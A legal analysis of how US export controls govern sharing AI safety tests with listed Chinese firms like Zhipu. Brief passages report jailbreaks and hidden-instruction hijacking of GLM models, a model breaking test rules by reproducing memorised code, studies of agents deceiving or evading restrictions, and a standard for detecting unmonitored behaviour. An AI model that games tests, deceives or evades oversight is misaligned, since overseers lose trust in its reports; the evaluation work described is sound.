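Only controlled content counts toward the American share, so the rule permits more than it appears to. BIS tells companies to count only content that would need a license to be sent to the destination country, and to ignore part 744, which contains the Entity List, when deciding this. The Californian suite is probably EAR99, so it would add nothing to the American share of the London program, even though sending the suite to Zhipu on its own would require a license. However, the American code has to be a real part of a foreign product, so a London institute that only added a new menu to the Californian suite would have a weak case for relying on the rule.

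The de minimis calculation uses market prices, which most free safety tools do not have, so an institute would need another reliable way to value them. The institute must also send BIS a report and wait 30 days before relying on the rule for technology that it has mixed with controlled American technology. Certain American encryption technology has no de minimis allowance.

BAAI's entry, unlike Zhipu's, has a footnote 4 designation, which can extend the license requirement to foreign-made items that contain no American parts. Before sending tests to BAAI, a London team would have to check both the code in the tests and the tools it used to make them. It could send the same tests to Zhipu more easily.

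Complying with the EAR does not excuse an institute from its own country's export rules. Allen and Goldston found that US allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List, but they did not survey Britain or Singapore.

### Information from a listed firm

Zhipu can send safety information to the United States without anyone needing a BIS license, since receiving something from abroad is not an export. An American lab could accept an incident report, a set of Chinese-language tests or a warning about a new kind of attack. Such information could be valuable because Zhipu's engineers see failures in their own models that outsiders don't.

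The lab should still check where the material came from. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a listed firm's sale of US-origin items as a red flag, because the firm may have obtained them without a license. The same concern would arise if Zhipu sent the lab an unpublished test set written by another American lab, and the recipient would need to ask how Zhipu got it.

Sending a reply is harder than receiving information, because the EAR also cover foreign files once they are in the United States. If Zhipu emails an unpublished testing program to California and the researcher fixes a bug in it, she probably needs a license to send the program back. On a literal reading of the rules, she would need one even to return the file unchanged, although Zhipu would learn nothing from it. A London institute that received the same program directly from Zhipu and fixed the bug without American code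 or technology could generally return it without a BIS license. An American lab can still thank Zhipu for a warning, take it seriously and say that it has seen the same problem. But it may have to withhold the details of its own fix, and Zhipu's engineers may become less willing to send warnings if they rarely get useful answers.

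## Which employees, subsidiaries and partners are covered

Once the California researcher knows that her test suite is subject to the EAR, she has to work out who counts as its recipient. This is easy if she sends it to Zhipu's head office, but harder if the request comes from a professor who spends two days a week at Zhipu, or from a company in which Zhipu owns a stake.

### Parties to the transaction

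A sender needs a license when a listed firm is a "party to the transaction" in any of four roles. BIS defines them for people filling out license applications, and the definitions suit shipments of goods better than emails:

- The purchaser is the person abroad who agrees to buy the item.
- The intermediate consignee is an agent, such as a freight forwarder, that takes possession of the item in order to deliver it.
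- The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the item.
- The end-user is the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it.

If the researcher emails her suite to Zhipu's engineer, Zhipu is both ultimate consignee and end-user, and there is no purchaser because nobody is paying. If Zhipu instead buys the suite for an unlisted university in Beijing, Zhipu is the purchaser, and the researcher needs a license even if nobody at Zhipu opens the file. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a license is also required when a listed firm acts as a purchasing agent or freight forwarder.

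A looser connection, such as sponsoring the conference where the researcher met the university's staff, would not give Zhipu any of the four roles. She should still ask whether the university plans to pass the suite on.

### Employees, former employees and students

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the license requirements for a listed organization also apply to its employees, officers, trustees and people in similar positions. Writing to an engineer at a listed organization through a private email address therefore does not avoid the requirements.

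The rules are much more lenient for former employees. An American company may hire someone who used to work for a listed organization, but the old job is a red flag that the company should look into first. The researcher can probably send an EAR99 test suite to an engineer who left Zhipu last month, as long as she has no reason to think he is collecting it for his old colleagues.

Students of a listed university are a red flag too, but BIS does not treat them as part of the university. It reasons that a student, unlike an employee, has no fiduciary duty to the university (a legal duty to act in its interests). BIS's answer does not cover doctoral students whom the university also pays as research assistants. A student who interns at Zhipu may have no such duty to his university, but he is working for the company, so sending him the suite seems no safer than sending it to the engineer.

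### Professors with a second job

Suppose a professor at an unlisted Chinese university is also Zhipu's chief scientist, and uses a university address to request the suite. BIS has answered a similar question, about whether a company can hire someone who still works at a listed university. It considers that person still subject to the university's restrictions despite the new job. By the same logic, the professor is a Zhipu employee whichever address the request comes from.

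One could argue that if the professor uses the suite only in a university laboratory, the university is the sole end-user and Zhipu isn't a party. The researcher would be unwise to rely on this without an advisory opinion from BIS, because the professor would still remember the prompts while working at Zhipu.

Weaker ties are harder to judge. A seat on Zhipu's board looks close enough to being an officer or trustee. A paid adviser might or might not count as representing the company, and someone who owns a few shares is not an employee. The professor's university colleagues are not part of Zhipu either, so the researcher could send one of them the suite unless she knows or has good reason to believe that it will end up with the professor.

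### A visit to San Francisco

Now suppose Zhipu's engineer visits the researcher in San Francisco. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not prohibit her from selling or giving him physical goods there. But under the deemed export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreign visitor who works for or represents a listed firm "may require a license", according to BIS.

The word "may" leaves some doubt. So do the four roles, because an end-user is by definition abroad and the engineer is in her office. But she should assume she needs a license, since Zhipu's entry covers everything subject to the EAR and BIS wrote its answer specifically about visitors like him.

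Nationality matters for most foreign visitors because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. In BIS's *deemed exports faqs*, an Indian who also becomes a British citizen counts as British. A new passport would probably not help Zhipu's engineer, because BIS's warning applies to any foreign national whom a listed firm employs. If he became a US permanent resident or citizen, the deemed export rules would not apply, as BIS's *Deemed exports* confirms. Even then, the researcher could not give him the suite knowing that he would send it to Beijing.

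The deemed export rules also leave out object code, the compiled form of a program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. She could give the engineer a compiled copy of her scoring program to use during his visit. Taking it home would require a license, and if she knew he planned to take it without one, she could be committing a violation herself. The exclusion doesn't cover the prompts, which are plain text and probably count as technology.

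### Mailing lists and workshops

A closed mailing list might have 60 members, one of whom works for iFlytek. Anything a member posts also goes to iFlytek. Most posts will be harmless, because opinions about policy are not technology. But a member in California who posts an unpublished method for stopping a model from leaking dangerous information probably needs a license, even if she intended it for the other 58 members.

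She may not know that the iFlytek employee is there, particularly if he signed up with a private address. That might not protect her. According to the preamble to the Affiliates Rule in the Federal Register (2025), BIS enforces Entity List requirements on a strict liability basis, so a sender can violate them without knowing it. Her knowledge would affect the penalty. Whoever runs the list should therefore ask members where they work, and either keep unpublished technical material off it or create a separate list for that material. (A list that anyone can join and read raises a different question, which is whether posting there counts as publishing.)

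Workshops have the same problem wherever they take place, since a speaker releases technology to everybody in the room. Organizers could open policy sessions to everyone and exclude the listed firms' staff from a technical session. This is legally tidy but awkward, because the remaining participants may be discussing the excluded engineers' models.

### Branches, subsidiaries and parents

A company's branches and operating divisions are legally part of it, so a listing covers them even if they use another name. A listing does not automatically cover subsidiaries, parents or sister companies that are separate legal entities. This is presumably why BIS listed nine related companies alongside Zhipu and listed six Inspur subsidiaries individually.

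The researcher can therefore send her suite to an unlisted subsidiary of iFlytek without a license, if the subsidiary is the actual recipient. The Bureau of Industry and Security encourages senders to check that the subsidiary is a separate legal entity and that the item is not ultimately going to the listed firm. If the subsidiary orders the suite as a front for iFlytek, both the subsidiary and any sender who knows about the arrangement are likely breaking the law.

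The rules for offices abroad are less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its current answers that branches are part of the listed firm and an entry applies to the firm wherever it is. But the preamble in the Federal Register describes the older rule differently, using the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The listing did not cover that office unless BIS had listed it too or there was information that the item was intended for the company in China. Someone sending unpublished tests to such an office should probably follow the stricter version and treat the office as listed.

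### The Affiliates Rule

BIS came to think that treating subsidiaries as legally separate made evasion too easy. A listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it until BIS noticed and listed that company too. The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's long-standing sanctions practice.

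The rule counts direct and indirect ownership and adds together the stakes of different listed firms. In a hypothetical adapted from the Federal Register, Zhipu owns 35 percent of Company C, and a second listed firm, whose entry is less strict, owns 15 percent. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. Zhipu's terms apply to C because they are stricter, and they would still apply if Zhipu owned 15 percent and the other firm owned 35 percent.

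Now suppose C owns 50 percent of Company D. The rule covers D too, although multiplying the stakes gives Zhipu only 17.5 percent of D and the two listed firms together only 25 percent. As JD Supra's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* explains, the calculation is separate at each level of ownership. If Zhipu owned 34 percent of C, the listed firms would together own 49 percent, and the rule would cover neither C nor D, even if C owned all of D.

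The Affiliates Rule covered companies based on who owned them. A company could be under a listed firm's control and still fall outside the rule, according to *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary of guidance that BIS issued with the rule. A large minority stake or shared board members would only be a red flag. But a sender who knew that a listed firm owned part of the recipient had to find out how much. If she couldn't, she needed a license or, in rare cases, a license exception.

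Complying with the rule could be a lot of work for a small nonprofit. Searching the government's combined list of restricted parties would no longer be enough, because most of the affiliates would not be on it, and private Chinese companies do not always disclose their owners. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce only about 170 extra license applications a year. That estimate does not count people who would decide that sharing a test suite wasn't worth the effort.

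The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS then extended the suspension to the same date.

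### If the rule returns

The rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. The table shows how that would affect someone sending an unpublished EAR99 test suite, if the listed firm's entry is as broad as Zhipu's.

| Recipient | During the suspension | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Listed firm's branch in China | Sender needs a license | No change |
| Listed firm's sales office in another country | Unclear | Sender needs a license |
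| Unlisted foreign subsidiary, at least half owned by listed firms | No license, but sender should check where the suite will end up | Sender needs a license |
| Foreign company in which listed firms own a smaller stake | No license, but sender should check where the suite will end up | No license if sender can establish the size of the stake |
| Unlisted parent company | No license, but sender should check where the suite will end up | No change, unless listed firms own half of the parent |
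| Listed firm's subsidiary incorporated in the United States | Affiliates Rule does not apply | No change |

The American subsidiary offers only a limited way to share the suite. Sharing it with the subsidiary's foreign employees could still trigger the deemed export rules, and the sender could not use the subsidiary to get the suite to the parent company in China.

Whether a joint laboratory is covered would depend on its legal form. If SenseTime and an unlisted university each owned half of a company that ran the laboratory, the returning rule would cover that company. It would not if SenseTime owned 30 percent and no other listed firm had a stake. Many joint laboratories may have no separate company, only a contract and some shared rooms. A sender then has to look at who employs the people receiving the material. If the rooms are in SenseTime's building, the shared address is another red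 flag.

When BIS introduced the rule, it issued a temporary license for some affiliates, including certain joint ventures with partners in the United States or friendly countries. That license expired during the suspension. Unless BIS issues a new one, a joint laboratory with a foreign partner could face the full restrictions as soon as the rule returns.

An affiliate of a listed firm could ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it from the firm's entry, but the committee would have to agree unanimously. An unlisted subsidiary working only on medical AI might have a reasonable case, but one building language models for Zhipu probably would not.

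Another extension seems quite possible. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, although *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that large disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), China then extended its own pause on export curbs for three critical minerals while waiting to see how Washington would enforce new chip rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that those rules already restrict data centers that provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is based in China, whether or not BIS has listed anyone involved.

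The Affiliates Rule could also return in a different form. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent, and said in November that it would consider them in future rulemaking. A threshold of 25 percent, for instance, would cover the joint laboratory in which SenseTime owned 30 percent. An American lab that already shares tests with a listed firm's affiliate would benefit from knowing the listed firm's exact stake before January.

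## Published research, open-source releases and fundamental research

Published material is not subject to the EAR, so if the California researcher publishes her test suite, she needs no license to send it to Zhipu. The recipient's employer and its ownership no longer matter. Publication is the main lawful way to get technical safety work to a listed firm, but it also makes the work available to everyone else.

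### The test for published material

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* contains the current test. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So people in general must be able to get the material, and anyone who has it must be free to pass it on. The section gives five examples of how this can happen.

Material sold by subscription counts as published if any individual who wants a subscription can have one, even at a high price. A newsletter on AI safety would probably not count if its editor turned away subscribers from Chinese companies. Copyright is not a restriction on dissemination for this purpose, according to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions.

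BIS treats material as published if it is available in a library that is open to the public, and it regards university libraries as open. A library still counts as open if it controls access only to prevent theft or keep users safe. If a university holds a doctoral thesis without making it readily available in the library, BIS treats the thesis as unpublished. The author may then need a license to send a copy abroad, unless the thesis came out of fundamental research.

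A conference has to be open, which BIS defines fairly generously. Everyone with the technical qualifications must be eligible to attend, and participants must be free to take notes. The conference can be held in any country. Organizers may charge a fee in line with their costs, ban recordings and select participants by scientific competence, even if they invite only the leading researchers among those who applied. A small AI safety workshop could easily fail this test, for instance if the organizers invite only people they know. Excluding listed institutions might also mean that a conference is not open, though BIS does not address this.

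Posting on a public website also counts as publication, and is probably the most useful example for AI safety. When BIS adopted the current wording in 2016, one commenter called online posting a loophole because the site might be obscure and the rule did not say how long the material had to stay up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed in its Federal Register notice that published technology is not subject to the EAR. By the same reasoning, a message to a mailing list that anyone can join and read is probably published, as long as members may forward it.

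According to BIS, the EAR do not restrict a researcher's ability to publish, so she does not need its permission. BIS also says the regulations do not cover technology that becomes public through the transaction itself. A method that is subject to the EAR because it exists only on her laptop can therefore stop being subject to them when she posts it. She may still have agreed to other restrictions, such as those in a government grant. Another lab's leaked tests also call for care, because BIS left other laws to govern material posted by someone other than its rightful owner.

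The fifth example covers material that is not public yet. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors and reviewers, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference, as long as she intends it to become public if they accept it. The clause does not exclude people at listed firms, so the researcher could presumably exchange drafts with an engineer at Zhipu who was a genuine co-author. The clause would not let her show him a test set that she never meant to publish.

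### What publication changes for a listed firm

Published material is not subject to the EAR, so a listing has no effect on it. BIS says it treats published patents the same way because anyone can get the information from the public record and pass it on, so export controls could not restrict access to it.

The researcher can therefore email her paper to Zhipu's engineer, explain it to him over the phone or present it at Zhipu's office in Beijing. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, gives its staff much the same test, with no exception for listed firms. The researcher should check that her email attachment contains only what she has posted.

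Section 734.7 has two exceptions, one for files for making guns and one for encryption software in control list category 5D002. This software can remain subject to the EAR after publication, but publicly available object code is not subject to the EAR if the corresponding source code meets the conditions of section 742.15(b). The Bureau of Industry and Security does not regulate a printed book of encryption source code, but the same code in electronic form remains subject to the EAR unless it qualifies for release.

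Most safety tools are unlikely to fall into this category, since a program that scores a model's answers does not need to encrypt anything. But a tool might use cryptography to let one lab test another's model without either lab revealing its files. The developer of such a tool should check the encryption rules before assuming that a public release is enough.

### Open-source tools and open weights

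An open-source safety tool in a public repository usually counts as published, because anyone can download it and its open-source license normally lets them share copies. However, this covers only the public part of the project. Suppose Zhipu's engineer finds a bug in the researcher's scoring program. She can post a fix in the public repository, where he can download it like everyone else, but she probably needs an export license to email him a fix that she plans to keep private.

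The same reasoning applies to model weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, modify and run the model, according to the Miami Herald. Suppose the researcher fine-tunes GLM-5.2 to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. Her modified weights are in the United States and nobody else has them. She probably needs a license to send them to Zhipu, even though Zhipu made the original model. If she posts the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, she no longer needs one.

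BIS does not appear to have explained how the test applies to releases that are only partly public, so this table contains interpretations.

| Form of release | Published? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public download, with a license that allows sharing | Yes | Anyone can get the files and pass them on. |
| Download after registration, with automatic approval and free sharing | Probably | Registration does not keep anyone out. |
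| Download after the developer approves each applicant | Doubtful | The developer can turn people away. |
| Public download, with a license that forbids some uses but allows sharing | Probably | The test is about dissemination, and people can still share the files. |
| Public download, with a license that forbids sharing | Unclear | BIS disregards copyright, but a contractual ban may go further. |
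| Release to selected partners only | No | The public cannot get the files. |

A model's license can probably ban military use without stopping the model from counting as published under the EAR. Banning users from passing copies to companies on the Entity List is riskier, because it directly restricts dissemination. A developer who added such a clause out of caution might bring the model back under the EAR and create an export license requirement that an ordinary open-source license would have avoided.

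A model's status can also change during a release. Zhipu first gave its next model, GLM-5.3, only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), and the weights later became public. An American developer that released a model this way would probably need a license to include a listed firm among the early partners. The requirement would end once anyone could download and share the weights.

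### Fundamental research

Section 734.8 of the EAR also excludes technology and software from fundamental research, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Both company and university research can qualify.

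This lets researchers discuss unfinished work. In one of BIS's examples, a US university is hosting a prominent Chinese expert on ceramics and composites, and a researcher there wants to describe unpublished results to the visitor. The researcher probably needs no license if the work took place at the university, publication is planned and no contract controls the release. The same would be true if they spoke in China. BIS adds that the researcher should probably assume that someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of potential military value.

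The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says an American company can collaborate with a listed university as long as the collaboration is limited to fundamental research. BIS was not asked about listed companies, but its reasoning seems to apply to them too, because the results of fundamental research are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whoever the partner is.

BIS warns that the inputs to a project may still be subject to the EAR. For example, a researcher who contributes a secret test set to a joint project with Zhipu probably needs a license for the test set, even if the partners plan to publish all their results.

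Restricting publication also ends the exclusion for whatever the researchers hold back. A sponsor may review a paper to protect patent rights or remove its own confidential information, but if it can keep the results as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies. This affects safety researchers at AI companies, who may need their employer's approval to publish. BIS says the results are not subject to the EAR once the company has cleared them for release without restriction and the researcher intends to publish them. The researcher could then discuss them with Zhipu's engineer before the paper came out.

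BIS applies the same rule to researchers who voluntarily withhold something because of security concerns. Only the withheld part becomes subject to the EAR. The California researcher is in much the same position because she has kept her prompts private. A decision to withhold is not retroactive, so if she had shared some prompts while she still planned to publish them, that earlier sharing would not be a problem, but she might need a license to share them again.

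### Testing an open Zhipu model

Publication works well when an American evaluator wants to test a listed firm's open model and tell the firm what it found. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested one such model, GLM-5.2. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which listed the company behind the model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without using the API of Zhipu, which is known internationally as Z.ai. CAISI tested the model on ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40.7 percent for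 OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. It wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and tried them both directly and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The model refused most of the requests either way, but it never refused when given ten ExploitBench tasks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

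Suppose the California researcher runs a similar evaluation with her own unpublished tests. She can download GLM-5.2 without a BIS license and run it on her own computers, so her prompts stay there. If she used Zhipu's programming interface instead, she would be sending her prompts to Zhipu, which could require a license and would let Zhipu record them.

Next, she posts a report online with her method, her scores and ten sample prompts. She emails it to Zhipu's engineer and they discuss it on a video call. When he asks how she calculated the scores, she can explain, because the method is in the report. She can also answer when he asks whether she thinks Zhipu should delay its next model, because her opinion is not technology.

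Then he asks to see the other prompts on which the model failed. She probably needs a license to read him even one of them, because the prompts are probably technology, she has decided not to publish them, and the published report covers only the ten samples. The same would apply if he asked how she generated the prompts and the answer was an unpublished technique. If she decides that an extra prompt can safely become public, she can add it to the online report and send him the link.

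### When publishing is slow or unsafe

Publishing a careful evaluation takes time. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The cover of CAISI's report on the model is dated July 8, but the report gives Zhipu's market value on July 17, so the public version probably came out at least a month after the model. Zhipu cannot recall an open model, so even if it had fixed every problem in July, people who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June would still have had the original.

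Publishing also means giving up confidentiality. A lab might be willing to describe an incident to Zhipu's safety team but not to journalists and its own customers. Zhipu may be similarly reluctant to make faults in its models public. The two companies can't solve this with a confidentiality agreement, because agreeing not to pass the information on would stop it from being published.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the most useful safety information is dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak helps attackers as well as the developer. A test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may contain questions and answers that are hazardous in themselves. (Private reports of some security flaws have an exemption of their own.)

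Hidden benchmark answers are usually harmless, but they lose their value if developers train on them. Zhipu described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could rule out contamination because it had created the test and kept it private. An American evaluator who emailed such a test to Zhipu would need a license and would have to trust the company not to train on it.

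Under the EAR, a researcher therefore needs no license to post a jailbreak where everyone can see it, including Zhipu and criminals, but she probably needs one to send it only to the people who could fix the model. A researcher who is careful with hazardous information is more likely to need a license than one who isn't.

BIS has a coherent reason for treating published and unpublished information differently. It can't control information that everyone already has, but it can try to stop a company it links to China's military from getting information that few others have. This reasoning makes more sense for a new training method than for a warning about a fault in Zhipu's own model, but Section 734.7 does not distinguish between the two.

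Researchers can often publish part of what they know. CAISI, for example, reported its results and described the kinds of malicious requests it used without printing the requests themselves. An evaluator can also publish an old test set after replacing it with a new one. This works if the set was secret only to keep its answers hidden, but a question about making a pathogen may still be dangerous years later.

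### How much useful work is public

One argument that the license requirement does little harm is that plenty of useful safety work on Zhipu's models is public anyway. Both CAISI and private companies tested GLM-5.2. The security company Semgrep measured how well the model found a common flaw that lets users open other people's records. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent, ahead of two versions of Anthropic's coding tool at 37 and 28 percent but behind Semgrep's own specialized system at 53 to 61 percent. Another company, Graphistry, found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security challenges.

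GLM-5.3 received even more attention. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but other evaluators also found the model unusually capable for one that anyone can download. AsiaOne reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) that the security firm Irregular had run GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result any open model had achieved in Irregular's tests.

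Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute published a detailed report on October 30. Evaluators disagreed about how far the model trailed the leading closed models. CAISI's parent agency estimated the gap at around four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, estimated it at six to seven months.

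Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so it could reach correct answers while breaking the rules of the test. AsiaOne reported that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Zhipu's engineers can read any of this work that is public without anyone in the United States applying for a license.

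This is good evidence that a listing does not cut Zhipu off from outside criticism, but weaker evidence that Zhipu gets what it would need to fix the problems. Eight of the nine capability tests in CAISI's main results table for GLM-5.2 are public (the exception is PortBench), but all three of its safeguards and security tests are private. Zhipu can therefore rerun most of the capability tests, but not the ones that measure how well its model resists misuse.

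In at least one case, the private tests also revealed more than the public ones. CAISI tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to process. None of the 31 publicly available attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open models, but not as long as the American closed models. A developer that used only the public attacks could have concluded that it had nothing left to fix.

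A developer may not change its model's behavior even after a clear public finding. In July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop exploits in CAISI's ten tasks. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, after delaying it by two weeks for more safety testing. The new model did not refuse any of the offensive tasks in Irregular's evaluation either. Zhipu may have had too little time to respond. It may also have wanted the model to do this work, since defenders use the same skills to find weaknesses. Alongside GLM-5.3, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities.

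## Exemptions made for technical standards and security flaws

The US government has made two exemptions that let Americans share unpublished technical information with listed firms, because it thought blocking the contact would hurt the United States. One covers work on technical standards and applies to any recipient. The other covers reports of certain security flaws and applies only to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that BIS listed in May 2019. The California researcher could use the standards exemption to share some of her work with Zhipu. But BIS does not appear to have issued a permission like Huawei's for warning an AI company about a dangerous flaw in its model.

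### How the standards exemption came about

A technical standard sets common rules for making or testing a product so that, for example, one company's phones work on another's network. Engineers from competing companies write many standards together in international committees and may have to explain unpublished technology to defend a proposal. Huawei's engineers sat on many of these committees, so after Huawei was added to the Entity List, an American who explained such technology in front of them might need a license.

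Four days after Huawei's listing took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a temporary general license, a standing permission for particular dealings with the company. The *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed companies to work with Huawei as necessary to develop standards for 5G mobile networks in recognized international bodies. BIS dropped that clause in August 2019 because it thought the existing rules were enough, and posted an advisory opinion on how the test for published material applied to Huawei.

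Ten months later, BIS withdrew the opinion and let companies disclose some technology to Huawei in standards bodies without a license, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Announces New Rule Targeting Huawei to Facilitate U.S. Technology Standards Development* (2020). The technology had to be EAR99 or on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only.

The June 2020 rule covered only Huawei and its listed affiliates. It did not help Americans who sat on standards committees with engineers from SenseTime or iFlytek, which BIS had listed eight months earlier. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told BIS that the Entity List had particularly affected its members' standards work. In most of the 22 relevant comments BIS received on the rule, commenters warned that companies were still uncertain about what they could do.

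Standards bodies generally don't know which company a participant works for, so an American company could not easily find out whether a listed firm was taking part. According to the Federal Register, American companies stopped sharing information in international bodies, and the bodies began to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet.

In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its authorization for standards work to all listed entities. *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) also added software and some cryptographic material. BIS stopped defining which organizations counted as standards bodies and instead defined which activities counted as standards work. It had concluded that losing American influence over standards threatened national security more than releasing some "low-level technology" to listed firms.

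The authorization lifted only the license requirements under section 744.11, so it did not cover all listed entities. Since June 2020, BIS had added more than 400 entities whose entries referred to other sections. One organization told BIS that, unless BIS broadened the authorization, its legal department would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend.

In July 2024, BIS removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the EAR through an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while BIS collected more comments. Senders no longer have to check who is on the committee, just as they don't have to check who reads their published papers. BIS also clarified that the exemption continues after a standard is published, and dropped a condition that compliance with the standard must be voluntary.

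### What counts as a standards-related activity

Section 734.10 currently defines a standard broadly, as any document containing rules, guidelines or specifications that many people can apply repeatedly to products or to the processes connected with them. A standards-related activity is the development, adoption or application of a standard. This includes revising, interpreting and implementing the standard, as well as conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets it).

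The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts technology and software released for such an activity on two conditions:

- The material must be EAR99, on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only, or in one of a few narrow categories of cryptographic and spacecraft technology.
- The standard must already be published, or the participants must intend to publish it.

BIS told commenters that a standard can count as published even if people have to join an organization and pay dues to get it, as long as anyone interested can join. One commenter asked BIS to change the definition of "published" because some organizations forbid copying their standards. BIS replied that the new exemption made the change unnecessary, although the exemption itself relies on that definition.

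Only the standard has to be public, so an American can show committee members unpublished material that never appears in the final text. The exemption could therefore help people share safety information that is too dangerous to publish.

### An AI safety standard with listed firms on the committee

Suppose an international committee is drafting a public standard for testing whether language models behave differently when they appear to be unmonitored. The California researcher and engineers from SenseTime and iFlytek are members. She proposes a test procedure and sends the committee 40 of her unpublished prompts and her scoring code to show that the procedure works. Her material is probably EAR99, she is releasing it to help develop the standard, and the committee intends to publish the result. She therefore needs no BIS license, but she would need one to email the same files to SenseTime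 for its own use.

Whether a release is exempt depends on its purpose. BIS noted in 2022 that one-on-one discussions unrelated to a standard would still require a license, and that seems to be true under the current wording too. If iFlytek's engineer asks her over lunch how her team trains models to refuse dangerous requests, and the standard is only about testing, an answer that reveals unpublished technology is not exempt. Her answer would probably be exempt if he asked why she worded one of the 40 prompts as she did.

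Once the standard is published, she could help SenseTime interpret it and run the test on its model. An American evaluator who never joined the committee could do the same, because BIS has confirmed that the exemption also covers outsiders who work with a published standard.

It is less clear what she could do if SenseTime's model failed. Explaining the result looks like part of conformity assessment, but giving SenseTime an unpublished training method to fix the model may go beyond that. One commenter raised a similar issue about "plugfests", private events where competing technology companies test whether their products work together, often before release, and exchange the details needed to make them compatible. BIS agreed with most of the comments in that group but did not specifically address plugfests.

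Some AI material will not qualify for the exemption, such as the closed weights of a very large model if entry 4E091 covers them, because BIS also controls those weights for reasons other than anti-terrorism. The exemption does not stop companies on the committee from training on the prompts, which is a good reason to send 40 rather than the whole suite.

Several commenters wanted BIS to cover other discussions in standards bodies, such as those about emerging problems in their industry. One organization complained that it was losing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. BIS did not add general information sharing to the definition. A committee writing a standard for AI incident reports could probably exchange information about a few real incidents to decide what a report should contain, but it should be careful about circulating new ones afterward.

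BIS would probably reject the argument that filing a report under a published standard counts as "implementing" it, because people could then exempt almost any exchange by first publishing a document on how to conduct it.

### An informal agreement between laboratories

Suppose an American lab and Zhipu make a confidential agreement to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge in the same way and to exchange questions and results. The exemption would not apply, because there is no published standard and no plan to publish one.

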